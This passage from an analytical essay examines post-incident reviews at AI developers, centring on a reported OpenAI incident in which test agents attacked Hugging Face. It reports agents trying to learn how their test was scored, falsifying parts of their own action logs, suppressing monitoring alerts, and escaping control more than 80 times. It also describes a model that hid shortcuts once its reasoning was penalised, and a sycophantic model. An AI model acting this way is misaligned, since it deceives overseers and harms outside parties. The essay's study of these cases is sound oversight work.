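| Clear authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart | 27 June and 7 July, when staff let the test continue and then restarted it |

For the most severe alerts, responders must now also pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the 27 June alert had counted as that severe, this rule would have required responders to justify continuing the test, whereas at the time they needed a reason to stop it.

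These changes would probably catch a repeat of the same incident, but they all govern what staff do during an incident, and none requires the people involved to meet afterwards. OpenAI describes some of them in the future tense, although they appear under the heading "Changes made". It says a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing, so the August report did not settle the questions about May, June and early July that matter most here.

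Some changes followed quickly. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of commitment than a list of intentions, but it doesn't show whether staff will pass on the next warning.

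### What outside investigators added

OpenAI also invited an outside assessment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and report on the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

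Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. A company that accepted the technical report's explanation might respond only by hiding its answers better. OpenAI's shorter account also covers the agents' preoccupation with scoring.

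The investigators also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. Israeli fighter pilots can trust the video from their cockpits, but a company reviewing an incident that involved agents may need a second record that the agents cannot alter.

The investigators did not examine OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the scope of the assessment, which centred on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the assessment's length as 91 pages and that of OpenAI's report as 37. Only OpenAI's report covers what its staff knew and decided, so the independent evidence is about the agents, and the company's account of its own decisions has no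 outside check.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues report that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stand by their findings. A facilitator who needs to be invited back has a similar reason to soften criticism.

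A commenter on a LessWrong post of the assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It would ideally have independent researchers carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

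### Flattery, garbled answers and a misplaced penalty

A year earlier, OpenAI had published a review closer to the Army's agenda. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and expected the change to be subtle. Instead, the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, started withdrawing it the following Monday and published the review four days after that.

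The review covers both the technical causes and the decision to release the model. Several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have combined to weaken the signal that had limited flattery. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests and a small trial with users looked good. The company now calls this decision "the wrong call".

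This is double-loop learning, because OpenAI changed its standard for a release as well as the model. It promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when trials with users go well. The review is also usefully blameless, since it names no one but still explains what the testers thought and why the company overruled them. But OpenAI summarises the testers' views instead of quoting them. It also sets no deadlines for its promises and names no one responsible for them, whereas an Army unit names who will carry out each fix.

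Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is a more conventional engineering review. Anthropic's model Claude had been giving some users worse answers since early August. The company had intended every user to get the same quality whichever computers handled the request, but three separate faults prevented this. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change on 29 August made the problem worse. Another could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

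The third fault dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers patched a bug that sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word. In August 2025 they removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The patch had been hiding a deeper bug, which then affected users. A team can therefore make a problem disappear and still have the wrong explanation for it, which is one reason to return to old reviews.

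Anthropic is candid about why it took so long to notice the decline. Its tests missed it, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change. The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the systems its customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

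*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

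Google's account uses the case to explain a policy, so it is closer to a published finding than to a full review, though it does state what the company intended, what happened and what lesson it drew. The case also resembles Edmondson's hospital units, where a low count of reported errors could mean that staff were disclosing less. The parallel is not evidence about people, because a model in training differs from a frightened nurse. But written reasoning is the closest an agent comes to giving its own account, and a company that penalises that reasoning may damage the record its reviewers need.

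### Failures that came back

The Anthropic reviews are the clearest test of whether a published review prevents a similar failure. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time in the company's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three overlapping changes, as in the previous summer. As before, the company found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

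Anthropic was no faster to fix or reverse the faults in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025 it took 30, 8 and 10 days from the release of each fault to its first fix or reversal, an average of 16. In 2026 it took 34, 15 and 4 days, an average of about 18.

However, the 2025 faults were in the computers that run Claude, while the 2026 faults were in the coding tool built on top of it. The earlier promises mostly concerned the computers, so Anthropic could have kept every one of them and still missed the new faults. One of the 2026 changes was also deliberate. The company reduced how long Claude thinks by default so that users would wait less, then reversed the change when they objected. There is also no way to count the failures that the first review prevented.

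After the second review, the company promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to the tool's standing instructions on each model, and to release risky changes gradually. These promises deal more directly with the shared weakness, that customers noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them.

In its 2025 review, OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers' unease. In 2026 its staff again noticed something odd while the work went on. But the earlier lesson was about product launches, and the work in June 2026 was not a launch. A team may not recognise a lesson that another part of the company recorded for a different purpose.

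Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). A published review may therefore be more useful to competitors than to the company that wrote it.

### How these incidents compare with the studied ones

The incidents that AI developers write up differ in almost every respect from the settings in which researchers have studied reviews.

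| | Experiments | Squadrons and hospitals | Serious incidents at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the task | Nearly the same task again, usually within hours or days | Several flights a day, or a few resuscitations a week | Rarely the same failure twice, though the way staff miss it may recur |
| Feedback | A clear score, usually at once | Cockpit video, or recordings from a defibrillator | Late and ambiguous, with 9 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |
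| Number of teams | One, of two to four people | One crew, or a surgical team that rarely works together again | Several, and sometimes other companies |
| Facilitator | Often a trained one, or a set list of questions | The formation leader, a surgeon or a researcher | Company staff, with outside experts in the largest case |
| Stakes | A low score | A crash, a patient's death or a place in the unit | Harm to customers and other companies, as well as jobs, lawsuits and official inquiries |

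Repeating reviews matters most. In the surgical trial, experience of debriefs was linked to mistakes only in simple operations, so a company that reviews only its worst incidents is using reviews where the evidence for them is weakest.

The number of teams matters almost as much, because the experiments tested whether members of one team learn from talking to one another. At OpenAI the useful facts were spread among a team that saw the board, responders who judged the alert, and leaders who approved the response. Nobody has tested whether a review works as well across such groups. It might work better, since these groups had more to tell one another than people who had just done a task side by side, but a meeting between teams also gives each one a chance to blame another.

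The alert of 27 June looked like a minor incident at the time. Minor incidents look much more like the studied settings because they happen often, a single team usually handles them, and the team can soon see whether a fix worked. The research therefore supports routine reviews of small failures and near misses more strongly than elaborate reviews of rare disasters. It also suggests inviting someone from another team who may have seen the same problem.

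### When a model writes the review

Frequent reviews take up engineers' time, and AI developers have started giving part of the work to their models. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 software conference talk, Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie calls Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. One New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of errors to about 200 accounts sending near-identical requests. They were among about 4,000 accounts that someone seemed to have created in bulk. Palcuie would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug, not as fraud.

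Claude is much worse at finding causes. When the cache that saves its servers from repeating work fails, the servers have more to do, so requests and errors rise together. Claude concludes from the graph that demand has grown and the company needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. An instruction to the model fixes this case, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others.

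The reviews that Claude writes have the same weakness. Palcuie gives it the chat messages, a transcript of the meeting and a template, and gets back what he calls an "80% story" that is readable and convincing. But Claude tends to name one root cause when an incident has several, and it does not know the system's history, such as why nobody tested a backup. Palcuie has seen the truth get lost when such documents spread through a company unchecked. His team now tells Claude to flag anything doubtful, and a review becomes official only after a person has resolved every flag.

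These are one engineer's observations, and models improve quickly. When Anthropic re-examined a faulty change behind the 2026 complaints, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the relevant code, and the slightly older Opus 4.6 did not. But even a better model cannot report what nobody wrote down, such as the earlier deletion in the invented case.

Engineers may also learn less when Claude does more of the work. Palcuie used to have less experienced engineers write post-mortems, partly so that they would understand the system. If Claude finds the fault and suggests a fix, and an engineer only approves it, he is not sure what the engineer has learned. He also worries that junior engineers will miss the easy incidents that prepare them for hard ones.

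Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes a team in which Claude responds first when the company's automated software tests fail. Claude posts its first analysis after a median of 14 minutes. It then writes its own post-mortem into a file of lessons, which it reads before every new investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team adds it to Claude's instructions. People get daily and weekly summaries.

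This system has an advantage over human memory because the file stays when engineers leave. The navy team that Ron and colleagues describe lost its new routine when two people left. But a wrong explanation also stays in the file, and could mislead every later investigation. Malhotra writes that Claude does not always get it right the first time and that engineers steer it during investigations, so people still correct some errors. Malhotra's favourite entry is one Claude wrote about Malhotra's own mistake of relying on a settings file before checking the data. Another engineer might not like having a permanent record of a mistake.

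The theory of reviews also gives reason for concern about summaries, because people who read one don't explain their own actions. A filmed review worked as well as a personal one, but the film showed a person working through their own decisions, and a weekly summary may not have the same effect.

The loss of practice may matter most when the model itself causes the trouble. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that agents will one day try to repair a fault, make it worse and bring in people only afterwards. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents had done, which Hochstein expects to be very hard. Engineers who had left routine reviews to a model would have less practice at this.

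A company could test this on minor incidents. It could randomly assign either the engineers or a model to write the first draft of each review, then give those engineers a simulated failure with a similar cause a few weeks later. With 104 engineers, the trial would probably detect a benefit about as large as that of a whole team review.

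## Discipline, lawsuits and disclosure: how exposed reviews at AI developers are

Staff at AI developers risk much more in a review than participants in most experiments on reviews, who could expect nothing worse than a low score. By early October 2026, two of the people who had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion for OpenAI had lost their jobs, and by mid-November California was suing the company.

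### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they were Tomek Korbak, the technical point of contact for METR, which led the outside assessment of the incident; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

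OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company's statement called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI gave Forlini no specifics, but employers often keep such details private, so this proves little.

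The researchers give a different account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing its policies as the work went on. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says a manager told him he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. He maintains that he kept his superiors informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to a news outlet. In their first interview, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026), Korbak and Balesni repeated that they lost their jobs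 for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. People might do that to hide a breach of policy, or because they discuss security weaknesses and worry about a stolen phone.

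Wang's case comes closest to the situation in a post-incident review. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. She says that she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that IT didn't, and that she later opened a sensitive email by accident. She told the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, she was fired for an honest error she disclosed at once, which a blame-free norm and a just culture would both forbid. If OpenAI has evidence of repeated or deliberate misuse, a just culture would allow the dismissal. No independent body has examined the evidence for either version.

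The three also wrote that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, since conduct that seemed normal one month could apparently end a career the next. They have an interest in that conclusion, and nobody has measured whether staff have become quieter. But their claim fits research on why employees stay silent, which finds that beliefs about punishment matter more than written policy. Even a justified dismissal could silence a team that doesn't know the reason for it. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. If it followed this one, staff would know the limits without anyone's case being reopened.

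Staff also need to see that speaking up changes things. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. Citing the New York Times, they said two employees had warned executives months before the intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. If so, better channels for warnings, such as those OpenAI promised in August, would not have been enough.

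### The lawsuit and the inquiries

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

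OpenAI disputes these allegations. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards.

Bonta relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. He wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each of the two corporate defendants for each violation. If a court counted every loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be small:

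80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could instead count the people the company misled, which would make the sum far larger. OpenAI may worry more about the orders and the loss of profits than about the penalty.

The suit is one of many proceedings. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists federal inquiries into the incident by the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee. Several state attorneys general are also investigating jointly, and those of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana have opened their own inquiries.

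Other developers are exposed to lawsuits too. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. They cite incidents including an AI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

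### How a review becomes evidence

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 20 August under the state's consumer protection law. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders the company to name every employee involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it, and to produce all documents relating to either. It defines documents to include drafts, annotated copies, text messages and recordings. OpenAI must also name everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* points out that this request has no time limit.

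The subpoena grew out of a letter in which 15 attorneys general also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, so Alabama may want the names partly to hear from the people named. Engineers deciding whether to speak in a review may still not want to be on the list. If the company in the invented case received a similar demand, it would probably have to produce its review notes, including the engineer's admission about the earlier deletion.

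US law lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and material it prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so a customer's lawyer could still question the engineer under oath about the earlier deletion. Alabama also requires OpenAI to list the author, recipients and subject of every document it withholds, so OpenAI must disclose who wrote even a protected review.

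These protections suit routine reviews badly, because a company that reviews every incident does so to run its business better rather than to prepare for court. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers had a security firm investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway and had shared this one with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The retailer Target had set up two investigations of a breach, one for its lawyers and one for the business, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

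The research gives most support to frequent reviews whose lessons reach other teams, but these are the hardest for an AI developer to keep out of court. Keeping a review secret enough to protect it would prevent most engineers from learning from it.

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings about the Hugging Face incident. It retained its outside experts to assist its lawyers, which may give it grounds to withhold their unpublished work as legally privileged. The arrangement could also make staff more careful about what they tell the experts, because the company's lawyers represent the company, not the employee. Privilege doesn't always hold, however. In a copyright case, a federal judge ruled that OpenAI had waived it and ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting a dataset (Bloomberg Law,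 *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records*, 2025). OpenAI said it would appeal.

Fixing a fault is legally safer than explaining it. US courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, but many do not extend this rule to the analysis behind the repair. The invented company could therefore correct its deletion tool without conceding fault, but the document explaining why the tool failed could be used against the company. The wording of a published review also matters. OpenAI's "should have" about the early signals comes much closer to admitting fault than its "could have".

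Opponents can use published reviews against a developer. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and Alabama's lawyers based some of their requests on a company blog post. Secrecy has legal risks too, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation by supplying little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

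### Reporting laws and protection for staff

Legislators have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The main laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to developers of the most capable models.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Employers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company |
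| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Nothing specific to AI, so the state's general labour law applies |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for new models, with fines possible from August 2026 | Without undue delay, which the EU's code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days | The EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the Act from August 2026 |

SB 53, as California passed it in 2025, might not have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The law makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that is reportable only when it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, though not one designed to see whether they would deceive the company. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen a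 safety law, according to The Next Web.

SB 53 protects safety employees who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would give limited help to someone in Korbak's position, whose dispute is about talking to METR. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which an engineer could use to report a near miss, but only if the danger is serious enough.

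In the EU, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose models commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined. The Next Web says the EU reporting duties that would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack start in August 2027, but that is the deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. A harder issue is that the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

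These laws give regulators information sooner, but they do little to make reviews franker. SB 53 requires only a short description of the incident, and California exempts the reports from public records requests. None of the three laws gives a company's own analysis the protection such analyses have in some other industries.

### How other fields separate learning from punishment

After a serious crash, the US Air Force holds two investigations. A safety board tries only to prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use their confidential statements or the board's conclusions to discipline anyone. The safety board then passes factual evidence, such as wreckage and flight data, to a separate accident board, which takes its own testimony without promising confidentiality and publishes a report that families and their lawyers can read. In 1984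 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential crash testimony from Weber Aircraft, an ejection-seat company that an injured pilot was suing.

The Air Force loses far fewer aircraft per flying hour than it did in the 1950s, but its aircraft, training and maintenance have improved too. No comparable air force has made the same improvements without a confidential safety board, so nobody can say how much the board contributes. Witnesses also have to give evidence twice, and bereaved families never see the board's conclusions.

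Civil aviation relies on a third party to collect reports of near misses. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because the FAA can suspend licences. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally escapes a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations are not protected. The system is therefore a just culture whose limits people know before they report.

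NASA has received about two million reports and says that it has never exposed a reporter's identity. In 2001 Denmark required aviation staff to report safety problems and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports to its air traffic control service rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the year after. That increase is too large to be chance, but Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so either could have caused it. More reports also do not prove that flying became safer.

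The National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil air crashes in the United States, and Congress has barred litigants from using its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. They may still use the factual records that its investigators collect. An injured passenger can therefore sue using those facts, but has to prove fault without the Board's opinion about the cause. Airlines and manufacturers can take part in an investigation, but they cannot send lawyers to represent them.

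Hospitals have a protection closer to what an AI developer would need, because it covers their own analysis. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its reviews of errors to a certified patient safety organisation. The law shields those reviews from most subpoenas and lawsuits, but not the patient's medical record, so a harmed patient can still find out what happened. In a 2019 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations. Of those, about 80% said its feedback had helped prevent errors. These hospitals' opinions may be too favourable, since the students in the fire-game experiment overrated what their reviews had taught them.

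All four systems depend on government. An AI developer can promise not to discipline staff for what they say in a review, and it can have an outside body collect near misses, but it cannot promise that Alabama will not subpoena the notes. Only legislators could give AI reviews the protection that hospitals have. The evidence they would rely on shows that people report more when they are protected, but it does not show that accidents become rarer.

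### Who answers for the company

Some critics think AI companies already have too much protection. Nguyen and colleagues object to describing the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned". In their view, the intrusion resulted from choices by OpenAI's managers, who set the agents' goals and loosened the rules for some tests. An inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour could help the company defend itself.

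Their timeline focuses on decisions. It covers the 64 days from 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, to 29 July, when the company found a last copy of a model still running. OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 20 July but took three more days to shut down the research models.

The objection is a fair criticism of how OpenAI handled the investigation, since no outsider has published an account of what its managers knew. A blameless post-mortem can have the same fault. If the group concludes that the process failed, it spares the on-call engineer who let the hacking test continue on 27 June, but it also spares the people who designed the process and decided how fast the tests should run. Double-loop learning requires questioning those decisions, which Argyris expects organisations to avoid.

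Nguyen and colleagues go too far, however, in treating interest in the model's behaviour as a distraction. OpenAI's training had reinforced the agents' probing, so a company that never asked about its agents' behaviour could secure its test environment and still train the same habit into its next model. Describing an incident as a loss of control also doesn't always help a company in court. Bonta uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 such incidents as evidence against it.

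A company can also be held liable when its staff are protected from punishment. Employers in the United States are generally liable for harm their staff cause by carelessness at work, whether or not they punish anyone for it. California's complaint names two corporate bodies and no employees, although it leaves room for up to 100 unnamed defendants. An injured passenger can still sue an airline whose pilot avoided a penalty by reporting to NASA.

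Executives are the difficult case because they speak in reviews and also make the decisions that make the company liable. A rule that protects whatever they disclose could let them escape responsibility by confessing. A company can avoid this by protecting what a person says in a review but not what that person did, provided that logs, emails or other people's testimony can establish the facts. The Air Force's accident board works this way. It cannot read a pilot's confidential statement, but it may take its own evidence from the pilot, and commanders are free to act on what it finds.

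In the invented case, the customer could sue over the lost records with the agent's logs as evidence, and the company could pay without disciplining the engineer. The company's ordinary records would show the product manager's decision to drop the confirmation step and the name of any executive who approved it.
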